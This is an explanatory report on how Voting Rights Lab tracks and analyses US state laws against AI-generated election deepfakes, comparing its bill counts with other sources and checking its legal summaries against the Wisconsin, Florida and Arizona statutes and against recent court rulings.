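# Voting Rights Lab's Tracking of State Laws on AI Election Deepfakes

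## Voting Rights Lab and how its bill tracker works

Voting Rights Lab is an American nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that follows changes to election law in the 50 states and the capital. Its main product is the Election Policy Tracker, a public database of election bills and laws already in force. When state legislators began introducing bills against AI-generated deception in elections, Voting Rights Lab counted and analysed them alongside bills on subjects such as voter ID, mail ballots, voter rolls and the powers of election officials. AI bills are a fairly small part of the tracker. In late March 2024 the organisation was following 1,678 election bills, according to its weekly digest, *The Markup* (2024). *States confront AI-generated election disinformation* (2024), an email newsletter it sent the next day, reported about 100 bills on AI, or roughly 6 percent of the total.

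A deepfake is audio, an image or a video that someone has made or altered, usually with AI, to show a person saying or doing something that never happened. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gives much the same definition. Many state laws instead use the term "synthetic media", which each defines differently. Voting Rights Lab's *New State Legislative Efforts to Stem the Tide of AI-Generated Election Disinformation* (2024) explains that Wisconsin's law covers any audio or video that generative AI produced in whole or in part. (Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request.) *Arizona SB 1359 (Deepfakes in Election Communications)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, says that Arizona's definition covers images, audio or video that someone has manipulated digitally to create a realistic but false impression. An honest campaign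 advertisement narrated by an AI voice is therefore synthetic media in Wisconsin, but probably not in Arizona.

### The organisation

Sources differ slightly on when Voting Rights Lab began. Idealist's *Voting Rights Lab*, a profile in the organisation's own words on a nonprofit jobs site, gives January 2018 as the launch date, while the National Task Force on Election Crises' *Samantha Tarazi*, a biography of the group's chief executive, dates its work from 2017. Tarazi co-founded the group, and Voting Rights Lab's *About Us* page credits her with leading the creation of the tracker. She and another co-founder, Megan Lewis, came from Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control organisation. InfluenceWatch lists Lewis as executive director in its profile of the group. InfluenceWatch is a project of the conservative Capital Research Center and a critic of Voting Rights Lab, but it is one of the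 few sources that trace the group's funding.

In its early years Voting Rights Lab operated under the New Venture Fund, a charity that accepts grants for projects without their own tax-exempt status. The Hewlett Foundation, a large private grantmaker, gave $505,000 through the fund in October 2021 (Hewlett Foundation, *New Venture Fund*, 2021) and another $124,000 in July 2022 (Hewlett Foundation, *New Venture Fund*, 2022). According to InfluenceWatch, the New Venture Fund cut ties in June 2022. Two months later Lewis started a new charity, the SD Foundation, which became the parent of Voting Rights Lab. It began with $4.8 million from the New Venture Fund, according to tax forms cited by InfluenceWatch. The size of that donation makes the split look more like a spin-off than a rupture, and the July grant suggests that the handover took more than a month.

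On its website, Voting Rights Lab calls itself "nonpartisan" and gives its tax status as 501(c)(3), the class of American charity that may not support or oppose candidates. Such charities can still take sides on policy, and the organisation has done so openly. Its Idealist profile describes a "campaign hub" that builds winning legislative and ballot-initiative campaigns, and Hewlett's grant pages put its advocacy at 20 states. It also has a sister body, Voting Rights Lab Action, which InfluenceWatch describes as an advocate for election policies favourable to Democrats. Reporters who quote the deepfake figures tend to use a milder description. StateScoop's *How state lawmakers, election officials are fighting AI deepfakes* (2024), for instance, calls it a "nonpartisan organization that analyzes election-related legislation". This is accurate but omits that the organisation wants particular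 bills to pass and others to fail. For deepfakes the omission probably does little harm, since the issue has not split neatly by party. In Wisconsin, a Republican legislator helped write the AI bill and a Democratic governor signed it.

### Why deepfakes reached the state legislatures

States write most of the rules for American elections, including federal ones, so a new election problem tends to come before 50 legislatures at once. California and Texas passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019, according to MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)*, but few states followed until generative AI became cheap and easy to use. In the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Wisconsin becomes 10th state with law aimed at AI in political ads*, Adam Neylon, a Republican who co-wrote the state's bill, argued that the technology was now accessible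 and could make fact and fiction in an advertisement nearly impossible to tell apart. NewDEAL Forum, in its guide for state and local officials, *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, judged a federal law before the 2024 election unlikely and urged the states to act first.

Two incidents gave lawmakers something concrete to point to. In 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, several audio recordings of conversations that had never taken place began to circulate; someone had made them with AI. Then, in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received robocalls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice just before the state's presidential primary. Paul Carpenter, who says he took on the job of imitating Biden with AI software, understood the aim as persuading Democrats not to vote, according to Connecticut Public (2024). Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls,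 gave a different motive. He said he wanted to publicise the dangers of AI and push lawmakers to act, as reported in NHPR's *New Hampshire lawmakers take on AI in political ads*. The state attorney general's office said the calls broke the law against voter suppression. (Voting Rights Lab's own analysis places the primary in February, which is a mistake.)

Whatever Kramer intended, he did get legislation, and New Hampshire now requires a disclosure on deceptive AI content in political advertising within 90 days of an election. By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, and courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

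### From bill to database entry

The fullest public account of how the tracker works dates from March 2022, when Amanda Zarrow, then Voting Rights Lab's director of legal and legislative tracking, demonstrated it at a training session for statehouse reporters. According to the National Press Foundation's write-up of the session, *Voting Rights* (2022), a team of lawyers updated the tracker every day and sorted bills by topic. Users could search by state, bill number or topic, including topics as narrow as interference with the certification of results. Each entry named the bill's author, linked to the current text, gave the latest action and included the lawyers' analysis, which covered how the bill differed from existing law. For most topics, the team also kept surveys of existing law, so reporters could look up a state's existing rule and how long it had been in place.

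A spreadsheet that Voting Rights Lab kept until May 2022 shows how it tagged bills by topic. It has a row for each state and 14 topic categories, all concerned with what the organisation saw as threats to election administration. Four columns under each category separate bills that legislators had prefiled, introduced, passed in at least one chamber or enacted. The "Penalizing Election Officials" category lists 60 bills, of which two had become law and 50 had got no further than introduction. The bill numbers link to tracker entries. One bill can carry several tags (Washington's H 2115 is in five categories), so adding up the category totals would count some bills more than once. Many of the category names, such as "Legislative Power Grabs", also express a judgement about the bills.

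The 2022 account of the tracker's scope still holds in 2026. Voting Rights Lab describes a database of existing law and pending bills in all 50 states and D.C., across more than a dozen issues. The organisation still called it the "State Voting Rights Tracker" in April 2025, in *The Lever* (2025), but had switched to "Election Policy Tracker" by the July issue. The best recent evidence on the lawyers' role is a footnote in The Markup of 24 February 2025, in which Voting Rights Lab called the tracker "people-powered" and explained that its election lawyers read and analyse the bills. They aim to do this immediately, but when legislatures convene and members introduce hundreds of bills a day, they start with the bills that are advancing. The database may therefore not be as current as the 2022 account of daily updates by lawyers suggests. For example, analysis of a deepfake bill filed in January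 that no committee ever hears would wait. Current descriptions are too general to confirm the individual fields of an entry, so the 2022 account remains the best guide to those.

It is not clear which topic tag the AI bills receive. Voting Rights Lab's newsletters and analyses do not list one, and none of the 14 categories used in 2022 fits. The tag could be "Criminal and Civil Enforcement", an issue heading the organisation has used for posts on its website, but this is a guess. That heading would suit a law such as Florida's, which makes omitting an AI disclaimer a misdemeanour, better than a law with only a small fine or none.

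### The impact labels

Voting Rights Lab assigns each bill in the tracker a topic and judges its effect. Its 2021 report *A Tale of Two Democracies* classified the 275 election bills that had become law by early December that year as "pro-voter" (109), "anti-voter" (47), neutral (27), and mixed or unclear (92). The tracker now uses softer labels, under which a bill "improves" or "restricts" voter access or election administration, or is neutral, mixed or unclear.

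A spring 2026 edition of Voting Rights Lab's *The Markup*, on President Trump's executive order about voter eligibility and mail voting, reported that the organisation was tracking 1,574 bills across 44 states and D.C. It judged that 724 would improve access or administration and that 324 would restrict them. The other 526, a third of the total, fell into the residual group. The share can be higher among bills that become law. *Red States Target Voters in New Stealth Attacks* (Democracy Docket, 2025) reported that, of 100 election laws states enacted in 2025, Voting Rights Lab found that 30 improved access and 27 restricted it, which leaves 43 with mixed or neutral effects. The residual group is hard to interpret because it combines bills that have little effect on voters, bills that help some and hurt others, and bills whose effect the lawyers could not determine.

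On a literal reading of the label, AI disclaimer requirements (rules that such content must carry a notice that AI was used) might well be neutral, since a notice on a campaign advertisement changes neither who can vote nor how officials run the election, at least not directly. One could also argue that they improve access to elections by protecting voters from deception about the date of an election or about a candidate. The published evidence leans slightly towards the second view. In The Markup of 25 March 2024, Voting Rights Lab listed Wisconsin's new AI disclaimer law under the heading "The Good News". However, the same heading covered the Wisconsin governor's vetoes of bills the organisation disliked and votes by New Hampshire town meetings to reject hand counts of ballots. The heading sorted the week's news, including vetoes of restrictive bills, so a bill's appearance there does not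 show that it was labelled as improving. The organisation welcomed the Wisconsin law, but there is no public record of which label its lawyers gave that law or AI bills generally.

Later 2026 editions are even less helpful. Voting Rights Lab's *The Markup* (2026) opens its 15 June edition with a total of 1,660 bills and its 24 August edition with 1,702, without splitting either total by impact. Both editions sort their items under "The Good News" and similar headings.

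### From the database to the newsletters

Most readers know the tracker through what Voting Rights Lab writes from it. The organisation's *Analysis* page describes all its reports, blog posts and other policy analysis as "powered by" the database. The Markup comes out weekly, though it dropped to every second week in the summer of 2025. The Lever, a monthly newsletter still running in January 2026, combines a longer analysis with reading recommendations and a preview of The Markup. In early 2024 the longer analysis was called Hot Policy Take and covered one policy question a month. March's was about AI, and April's, *Forcing eligible voter purges through legislation & litigation* (2024), was about the upkeep of voter lists. By July, The Lever's lead item was called a "blog post".

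Voting Rights Lab covered Wisconsin's law in all three publications. Governor Tony Evers signed it on Thursday 21 March 2024. The following Monday, The Markup carried a short item on the requirement, the $1,000 fine for each violation and some critics' complaint that the fine was too small to deter anyone. The item ended by noting that Wisconsin was the tenth state to pass a law on AI in political advertising before the 2024 elections. The surveys of existing law are useful for that count, because a reporter in Madison can easily find the Wisconsin bill but not the other nine. On Tuesday Voting Rights Lab reprinted the item in The Lever, below a link to the Hot Policy Take, which compared Wisconsin's approach with those of Florida and Arizona. The Wisconsin bill is listed as S.B. 644 in the newsletters but as A.B. 664 in the Hot Policy Take.

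Voting Rights Lab revised the Hot Policy Take on 18 June 2024 because the number of AI bills had kept growing. The revision added that Florida's governor had signed H.B. 919 in April, but left in a March sentence in which the bill still needed his signature. The piece therefore contains text from both March and June, which matters when citing it.

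## What the counts of AI election bills measured

Voting Rights Lab's counts of AI election bills date from about four months in 2024. In spring 2023, it gave totals only for the whole tracker, such as 1,789 bills on 15 May, with no separate figure for AI. There was less to count in 2023, when only Minnesota, Washington and Michigan enacted election deepfake laws, according to the bill-by-bill *Tracker* from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports such laws.

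### The 2024 figures

The series starts with the 100 bills in 39 states that Voting Rights Lab reported in The Lever of 26 March 2024. Its Hot Policy Take, revised on 18 June, put the total at 118 bills in 42 state legislatures. Voting Rights Lab's *Summer Watchlist* (2024), from 30 July, raised the number of legislatures to 43 but gave no total for bills. It also reported that legislation had passed in 14 states and that a bill had passed its first chamber in another 18.

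In July, Voting Rights Lab treated the AI bills as a reason for optimism and grouped them with new protections for election workers. *Reforms and Restrictions* (2024), its year-end review published on 13 December, covers proof-of-citizenship rules, fights over who controls election boards, voting rights for people with felony convictions, and lawsuits over mail ballots and voter lists. It does not mention the AI bills or give a final 2024 figure for them.

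### What one "bill" could be

Voting Rights Lab counted any bill "containing provisions" intended to regulate AI's potential to produce election disinformation. Under that definition, a two-page bill on AI disclaimers and a long election bill with a single clause on deepfakes each count once. Minnesota's H.F. 4772 is one of the long bills. The December review praised it as the Minnesota Voting Rights Act and did not mention deepfakes, while Public Citizen lists it among the deepfake laws of 2024. New York put its first deepfake provision in the state budget.

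One proposal can also appear in several bills. Idaho legislators introduced the same proposal three times, as H.B. 426, H.B. 565 and finally H.B. 664, which became law. Wisconsin had two bills, and Public Citizen records that A.B. 664 became law in March 2024 and that S.B. 644 failed in April. Voting Rights Lab's newsletters gave the number of the failed bill, which explains the mismatch in its coverage of Wisconsin. Voting Rights Lab did not say whether it counted such bills separately or as one, so its March count of 100 bills may have included noticeably fewer than 100 separate proposals.

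The totals were also cumulative. In June, Voting Rights Lab wrote that it "has tracked" 118 bills, many of which were already dead. AI bills had failed in Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Tennessee and other states.

The July figures counted 14 states where legislation had passed and 18 where a bill had cleared one chamber. Bills in many of the 18 were no longer advancing, so adding the two groups to get 32 overstates how many states had a law or were close to one. South Dakota's S.B. 96, for example, passed the Senate in February 2024 and failed the same month. By Public Citizen's dates, bills had cleared one chamber and then died before the end of July in at least 11 states that had no deepfake law. Only two more states enacted a first law by the end of the year, Delaware in October and Massachusetts in November, and the Massachusetts law expired in February 2025.

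Louisiana's legislature passed two AI bills in May 2024, but the governor vetoed both in June. A count of states where legislation has passed could therefore include Louisiana, even though neither bill became law.

### One month, several totals

At about the time of the July watchlist, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute affiliated with New York University, released its own analysis. It found laws in 19 states, according to NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*. Voting Rights Lab had 14. The two figures look like a disagreement, but they mostly reflect different start dates. Public Citizen's table gives the month in which each bill became law, so it is possible to work out what different ways of counting would have produced at the end of July 2024:

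| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| AI election bills enacted in 2024 | 17 |
| States that enacted at least one of them | 15 |
| States that enacted their first such law in 2024 | 14 |
| States whose legislature passed a bill in 2024, including Louisiana's vetoed ones | at least 16 |
| States that had enacted a law since 2019 | 19 |

The difference between 14 and 19 is the five states with earlier laws: California, Texas, Minnesota, Washington and Michigan. StateScoop's report on the March count also described the bills as introduced or passed "this year", which fits a count that started in January 2024.

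Minnesota already had a law from 2023 when it enacted H.F. 4772 in May 2024. Including Minnesota, 15 states acted in 2024. Voting Rights Lab may have counted only states that were new to the subject, or it may not have classed H.F. 4772 as an AI bill.

Both numbers appear in September reports from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan organisation that serves legislators and their staff. On 3 September NCSL (2024) reported 14 enactments "in 2024 alone", and on 12 September NCSL (2024) reported 19 states with laws since 2019. The first figure literally means 14 bills, but Public Citizen lists 18 bills enacted by 3 September, so NCSL probably meant 14 states, unless it used a narrower definition.

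Voting Rights Lab's publications also use different start dates for their counts. The March count, which ranked Wisconsin as the tenth state, must include laws from earlier years, because only six states had enacted one in 2024 by the end of that month. The July count of 14 appears to exclude those earlier years. Comparing the two counts would suggest that four states had followed Wisconsin, when nine had.

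Totals for bills vary much more than totals for states, mainly because the groups counting them used different definitions. The Brennan Center counted 151 bills introduced in 2024 on deepfakes "and other deceptive media meant to fool voters", as NBC News put it, which could include footage edited without AI. Voting Rights Lab had counted 118 six weeks earlier, and NCSL counted "over 100" on AI and political messaging. Public Citizen's table lists about 90 from the 2024 sessions. Depending on the total used, between about a tenth and nearly a fifth of the bills had become law by the end of July.

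The same sources nearly agree on how many states were involved. Public Citizen's list has 2024 bills from 41 states, and Voting Rights Lab counted 43. The Brennan Center's 19 states with laws and 26 others with bills make 45, but that includes Texas, which had a law from 2019 and, on Public Citizen's list, no new bill until November 2024. The counts of states where a bill had cleared at least one chamber are also close. Public Citizen counted 29 in May 2024, in a statement reposted as RNA News' *15 states enact laws to regulate ai deepfakes in elections* (2024), and Voting Rights Lab's July figures add up to 32. The 2024 counts of states are therefore safer to cite than the counts of bills.

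Axios' *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections* (2024) gave the one state count that was much lower than the others. It found in September that at least 26 states had passed or were considering bills, compared with Voting Rights Lab's 43 legislatures, probably because Axios left out bills that had already died. By Public Citizen's dates, 19 states had laws at that point and six more had bills pending (Delaware, Massachusetts, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania), for a total of 25, one fewer than Axios' figure.

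Ballotpedia's totals for deepfake laws cover every subject, including sexually explicit material, fraud and property rights. It counted 52 laws enacted in 2024 by 10 July, and 64 by the same date in 2025. Its separate count of states with laws on political deepfakes, which rose from 21 to 28 between January and July 2025, is the one to compare with the other counts. The 48 states in Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) are those with laws on sexual content, not those that regulate deepfakes in elections.

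### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

States kept passing election deepfake laws after 2024. Public Citizen lists seven that enacted their first in 2025: Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. Voting Rights Lab gave the subject little space in its newsletters. Its October 2025 Markup, in which it reported tracking 1,737 bills, has no item on AI, and neither does the round-up of the year in its December Lever. In that round-up, Voting Rights Lab looked at how President Trump's elections agenda had fared in the states and counted 37 restrictive laws, the most since 2021, and 51 that improved voting or elections, the fewest since it began tracking.

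In the mid-June 2026 edition of The Markup, Voting Rights Lab reported that Louisiana's governor had signed a strict voter ID law but did not mention H.B. 459, a deepfake law the state also enacted that month. Most of the edition covers voter ID, mail ballots, citizenship checks against a federal database, redistricting and court challenges to Trump's executive order on elections.

None of this shows that Voting Rights Lab stopped tracking AI bills. The June edition has around a dozen items drawn from 1,660 bills, so each week's edition leaves out nearly everything in the database. The Louisiana law could also have appeared in another edition. But AI gets less emphasis in these later editions, which have neither the separate totals nor the monthly analysis it had in 2024.

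### Alaska's S.B. 64

Legislators sometimes remove the deepfake provision from a bill, as they did with Alaska's S.B. 64. A senator introduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it that May. Public Citizen tracked it as a deepfake bill, and the tracker's entry for it now ends with "Election deepfake provision removed".

In spring 2026, Voting Rights Lab covered S.B. 64 as a broad election bill, listing it among those that would improve voter access or election administration. The Alaska House had passed a reduced version that would overhaul voter list maintenance and let voters fix mail ballots at risk of rejection. Voting Rights Lab named three things the House had cut: an end to the witness signature on mail ballot envelopes, rules for drop boxes, and a permanent absentee voter list. Voting Rights Lab did not mention deepfakes. Public Citizen does not say when the deepfake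 provision was removed, so it may have been cut at an earlier stage, or Voting Rights Lab may have thought it too minor to list.

The Senate accepted the House's changes, and the bill went to Governor Mike Dunleavy. Even if he signed it, the bill could not give Alaska an election deepfake law. Two other bills that might have done so, S.B. 2 and S.B. 33, failed in May 2026.

S.B. 64 is hard to classify when counting bills by their provisions. A 2025 total could reasonably include it, both as a bill introduced and as one that had passed a chamber. But if a tracker tagged it as an AI bill in 2025 and nobody removed the tag, the final vote would wrongly appear to be the passage of a deepfake bill. In Illinois, legislators folded four separate deepfake bills into a larger election bill, H.B. 1832, in May 2026. A tracker could count these as one proposal or five bills, depending on its method.

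### How many states have laws now

The 2024 figures are out of date. The current total is 31 states, which NCSL reported in June 2026 and Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) repeated in October. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, count 29 because they leave out the blocked laws of California and Hawaii. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31, and Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, still used that figure on election day, 3 November.

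Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* announced Maryland as the 30th state in May 2026, and Louisiana followed in June. Public Citizen's table of 21 October has 31 states without Hawaii, whose law it marks as struck down, and 32 with it. NCSL's 31 includes Hawaii, so the two lists must differ by at least one state. Timing may explain the difference, since Louisiana enacted its law in the same month as NCSL's count.

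The number of laws that states can enforce is less certain. California enacted one, A.B. 502, in September 2026, according to Public Citizen. The same month, a judge found Montana's law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Both events came after NCSL's June count, so its figure of 29 laws in effect may already be out of date, though the total of 31 states that have enacted one still holds.

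## The analysis of state laws, checked against the statutes and the courts

The Hot Policy Take on Wisconsin, Florida and Arizona is Voting Rights Lab's main legal analysis of AI in elections. It correctly describes the states' main approaches, with Wisconsin and Florida relying on disclaimers and Arizona combining a disclaimer requirement with a right to sue. But several details do not match the laws the governors signed, and some could mislead people who have to comply with these laws or want to use them.

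The enacted texts are the Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024), the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2024-126* (2024), the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024) and, for Arizona's H.B. 2394, the section of the state code it created, the Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person*. They provide as follows:

| | Wisconsin A.B. 664 | Florida H.B. 919 | Arizona S.B. 1359 | Arizona H.B. 2394 |
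|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Political committees | Whoever paid for, sponsored or approved the ad | Anyone who makes and distributes the deepfake | Publishers; for paid ads, only those behind the ad |
| Content | Audio or video "substantially produced" by generative AI, in election or referendum ads | AI content showing a real person doing something that did not happen, made to injure a candidate or deceive on a ballot issue | Realistic fake of a candidate on the ballot, made to injure and mislead | Convincing AI imitation of a candidate or any Arizona citizen |
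| When | Any time | Any time | 90 days before an election | Any time; two years to sue |
| Notice | Fixed wording | Fixed wording, with minimum sizes | Any clear and conspicuous disclosure | None required, though a clear one would probably defeat a suit |
| Penalty or remedy | Up to $1,000 per intentional violation | Misdemeanour, plus any civil penalties | Daily civil penalty | Usually a court declaration |
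| Exceptions | Broadcasters and hosts | None listed | Satire, parody, online platforms | Satire, parody, commentary, criticism, art; platforms carrying others' content |

### Wisconsin and Florida

Voting Rights Lab understated the reach of Wisconsin's law when it wrote that the law applies to "certain political campaign-affiliated entities" and does not address anyone else. The official analysis printed with the bill, in the Wisconsin Legislature's *AB664* (2023), lists political action committees and independent expenditure committees among those that must add the notice. Such committees may have to state in their ads that no candidate authorised them, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *What is an Attribution?*, so "campaign-affiliated" does not describe them well. The law firm Stafford Rosenbaum reads the enacted version the same way in its guide, *Wisconsin’s New Regulation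 of AI and Deepfakes in Political Communications*.

The law does leave a smaller gap. The AI rule applies only to what is covered by two paragraphs of the state's older rules on naming who paid for an ad. The current code published by the Wisconsin Legislature shows that it leaves out the next paragraph, which deals with individuals and non-committee groups that spend more than $2,500. An individual who buys a deepfake ad therefore probably does not have to label it, although an independent expenditure committee that buys the same ad does.

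Voting Rights Lab also dropped the word "substantially" from the definition of synthetic media. That word may exclude ads that AI has only lightly retouched. The $1,000 penalty is a maximum and applies only to intentional violations. An audio ad must carry the notice at the beginning and the end, and a video must show it throughout every portion that contains synthetic media. According to Hurley's *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Used in Political Advertising* (2024), the state Ethics Commission investigates violations and can write limited exceptions.

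The Florida summary has a more basic problem. Voting Rights Lab wrote that the law requires disclaimers for AI-generated products "of a certain size and/or length", but the statute's size and length rules apply to the disclaimer itself. For example, it must be in bold type of at least 12 points in print, fill at least 4 percent of the picture height on television, and last at least three seconds in audio. The law requires a disclaimer only when the content falsely depicts a real person and was made with intent to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue, so a campaign that uses AI to put a sunset behind its own candidate doesn't need one.

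The omission also undermines a comparison. Voting Rights Lab contrasted Arizona's laws with the other two because Arizona's apply only to digital impersonation. But Florida's law also requires the content to depict a real person, who can be anyone, not just a politician.

A sentence left over from March still describes H.B. 919 as unsigned, which is a minor error by comparison. Governor Ron DeSantis approved the bill on 26 April, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 919* (2024).

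### Arizona

The heading of the Arizona section includes "Criminal Felonies", but neither Arizona law creates any crime. The earlier Senate version of the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024) made a violation a misdemeanour, or a felony if it was repeated within five years or meant to cause violence. A House committee then replaced the criminal penalties with a daily civil penalty, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359*. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the amended bill on 29 May. When Voting Rights Lab revised its analysis three weeks later, it added the signing but seems to have kept the old heading.

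The same amendment removed exemptions for broadcasters and news publications, which probably explains why Voting Rights Lab lists "media" among the exceptions in Arizona's laws. The closest provision in either enacted law is a rule in H.B. 2394 that protects a station or website that only runs someone else's paid ad. Akin's *Arizona Senate Bill 1359 Signed Into Law by Governor* (2024), a law firm's summary dated the day of the signing, also describes media exceptions that the final text lacks.

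Voting Rights Lab wrote that Arizona's S.B. 1359, "like the Florida law, imposes civil penalties". Florida's statute allows civil penalties as well as a criminal one, but the comparison leaves out the biggest difference between the two laws, which is that a sponsor in Florida risks up to a year in jail. Arizona borrowed its penalty from the fines for late campaign finance reports, which the Arizona Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension* sets at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. Someone who distributed an unlabelled deepfake for all 90 days would owe $2,025.

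The description of H.B. 2394 is the least accurate. Voting Rights Lab says an aggrieved party could sue for an injunction, and in certain circumstances for damages. The enacted law usually allows only a declaration, a formal court finding that the recording or image is a digital impersonation. Injunctions and damages are available only if the fake is sexual or shows the person naked, the person is not a public figure, and the publisher knew it was fake or failed to correct it within 21 days of finding out. A candidate would almost certainly count as a public figure, and so could not use this law to get a deepfake taken down.

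Public figures can still get a declaration, although the exception Voting Rights Lab mentioned seems to suggest that they cannot sue at all. A judge must rule on a request for a preliminary declaration within two working days, and a candidate qualifies if the election is no more than 180 days away. The candidate must prove the case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Any citizen of Arizona can also use the law, not only candidates and elected officials as Voting Rights Lab wrote.

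The bill's short title may have added to the confusion, since it was still "candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief" when legislators sent the bill to the governor, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394*. Both bills also created a section numbered 16-1023, but S.B. 1359 now appears in the Arizona Legislature's *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*.

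Most of these mistakes would not hurt a reader who only wants to know how three states approached the problem, but the statutes are a safer source for anyone who needs to comply with the laws, sue under them or report on them. The February date for New Hampshire's January primary is harmless. The Wisconsin error could do the most harm, because a political action committee that relied on the page could leave off a notice the law requires. In Arizona, a candidate could go to court expecting an injunction and find that none is available, and a reporter could warn of felony charges that do not exist.

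### Too weak or too broad

Megan Bellamy, then Voting Rights Lab's vice president of law and policy, thought Wisconsin's law did not go far enough. Interviewed for *States move to label deepfake political ads*, a CQ Roll Call story on ArcaMax, she objected that the law covered only campaign-affiliated entities. She also said a political action committee or a campaign might decide that a deepfake was worth a $1,000 fine if it went viral. Her second criticism is the stronger one, and she was right to assume that the law covers political action committees.

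Spending in 2026 supports her point about the fine. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that campaigns and groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads by 11 October. That is an average of roughly $620,000 per ad, so a single $1,000 fine would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost. A few expensive races probably raise the average a lot, and Wisconsin could perhaps count each airing as a separate violation, since its statute does not define a violation. Even so, the fine looks small for a well-funded committee, as does Arizona's maximum of about $2,000.

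*States rush to combat AI threat to elections*, an article by the state news network States Newsroom republished in Hoptown Chronicle, found further gaps in the measures Voting Rights Lab had analysed. Wisconsin's law does not cover "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing software. New Mexico's law and one of Arizona's bills applied only in the 90 days before an election, although a deepfake released earlier could still affect the vote. The article also warned that Arizona would still allow a fake news anchor. That is only partly true of the final laws, since a real anchor who is an Arizona citizen could seek a declaration under H.B. 2394, but if the anchor were invented, there would be no real person to bring the case.

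The opposite complaint is that such laws restrict too much speech. American courts strongly protect political speech, including satire and exaggeration, and a rule broad enough to cover every deceptive video will also cover some jokes. Wisconsin's law has no exception for satire and applies whether or not anyone was likely to be fooled, so a committee that made an obvious AI cartoon of an opponent would have to label it for as long as it was on screen. Powers Gardner and Cleland's 2026 article called for punishing deception narrowly instead of banning the technology, an approach closer to the Florida and Arizona definitions.

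Bellamy thought the states had chosen disclaimers with this objection in mind. She told CQ Roll Call that they were trying to deal with AI content "without overshooting it" and inviting First Amendment arguments. This was her reading of legislators' motives, but the history of S.B. 1359 fits it. The House committee that removed the crimes from the bill also narrowed the definition to fakes "intentionally calculated to mislead a reasonable person". The two complaints are hard to address together because covering more speakers, lengthening the window or raising the penalty would make a law stronger but would also give a court more reason to strike it down.

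### What the courts decided

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, an early test of state deepfake laws, Christopher Kohls challenged A.B. 2839, California's 2024 law against materially deceptive election content. Kohls had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He accepted that the state had an interest in protecting elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to, since people could answer false content with their own speech or sue for defamation. The law allowed parody if it carried a label, but he also objected to the label requirement because a label of the required size would have filled Kohls's whole screen.

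Hawaii's law prohibited deceptive deepfakes of candidates unless they carried a disclaimer, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it. Courts have permanently blocked both Hawaii's law and California's on First Amendment grounds, according to Axios. Both states have since turned to rules that are not specific to elections, except for California's A.B. 502. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images, took effect in August 2026, and Hawaii passed a law in July against ads that use deepfakes of people without their consent.

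Both blocked laws allowed some otherwise banned content if it carried a label. Arizona's S.B. 1359 similarly prohibits certain deepfakes unless they carry a disclosure. It may be safer in court because it exempts satire without requiring a label and covers only fakes that the creator knows are false and intends to be damaging. No court has settled whether these differences protect it.

The clearest challenge to Bellamy's view is the September 2026 ruling that Montana's law is likely unconstitutional. MediaPost reported that the law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that the judge, Susan Watters, sided with a political action committee accused of breaking the law. A disclaimer requirement can therefore face the same objection as a ban.

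The ruling's threat to other states' laws is uncertain because it comes from one district court, and "likely" leaves the final decision open. Montana's law also singled out negative ads, which may have made it more vulnerable than a rule covering all AI content. If courts object mainly to that targeting, Wisconsin's broad but neutral notice could be easier to defend than Florida's or Arizona's, which apply to content meant to injure a candidate. If courts care more about how much harmless speech a law burdens, Florida's and Arizona's would be easier to defend.

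Most states have stayed with disclaimers. In August 2026, Axios listed three states with bans in effect. The bans in Minnesota and Texas apply for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland's applies all year. The other states with laws in effect required disclosures, and some, such as Colorado and Utah, require details like who created the deepfake and how they edited it. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, saw no consensus emerging in state law. This is compatible with Axios's list, because states largely agree on using a label, but a national campaign still has to work out which ads need one in each state and how to word it.

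### Enforcement in the 2026 midterms

Voting Rights Lab promised at the end of the Hot Policy Take to watch which measures states implemented and tested in the 2024 elections, but its year-end review did not follow up. The laws faced a much harder test in the 2026 midterms, because by then AI ads were common.

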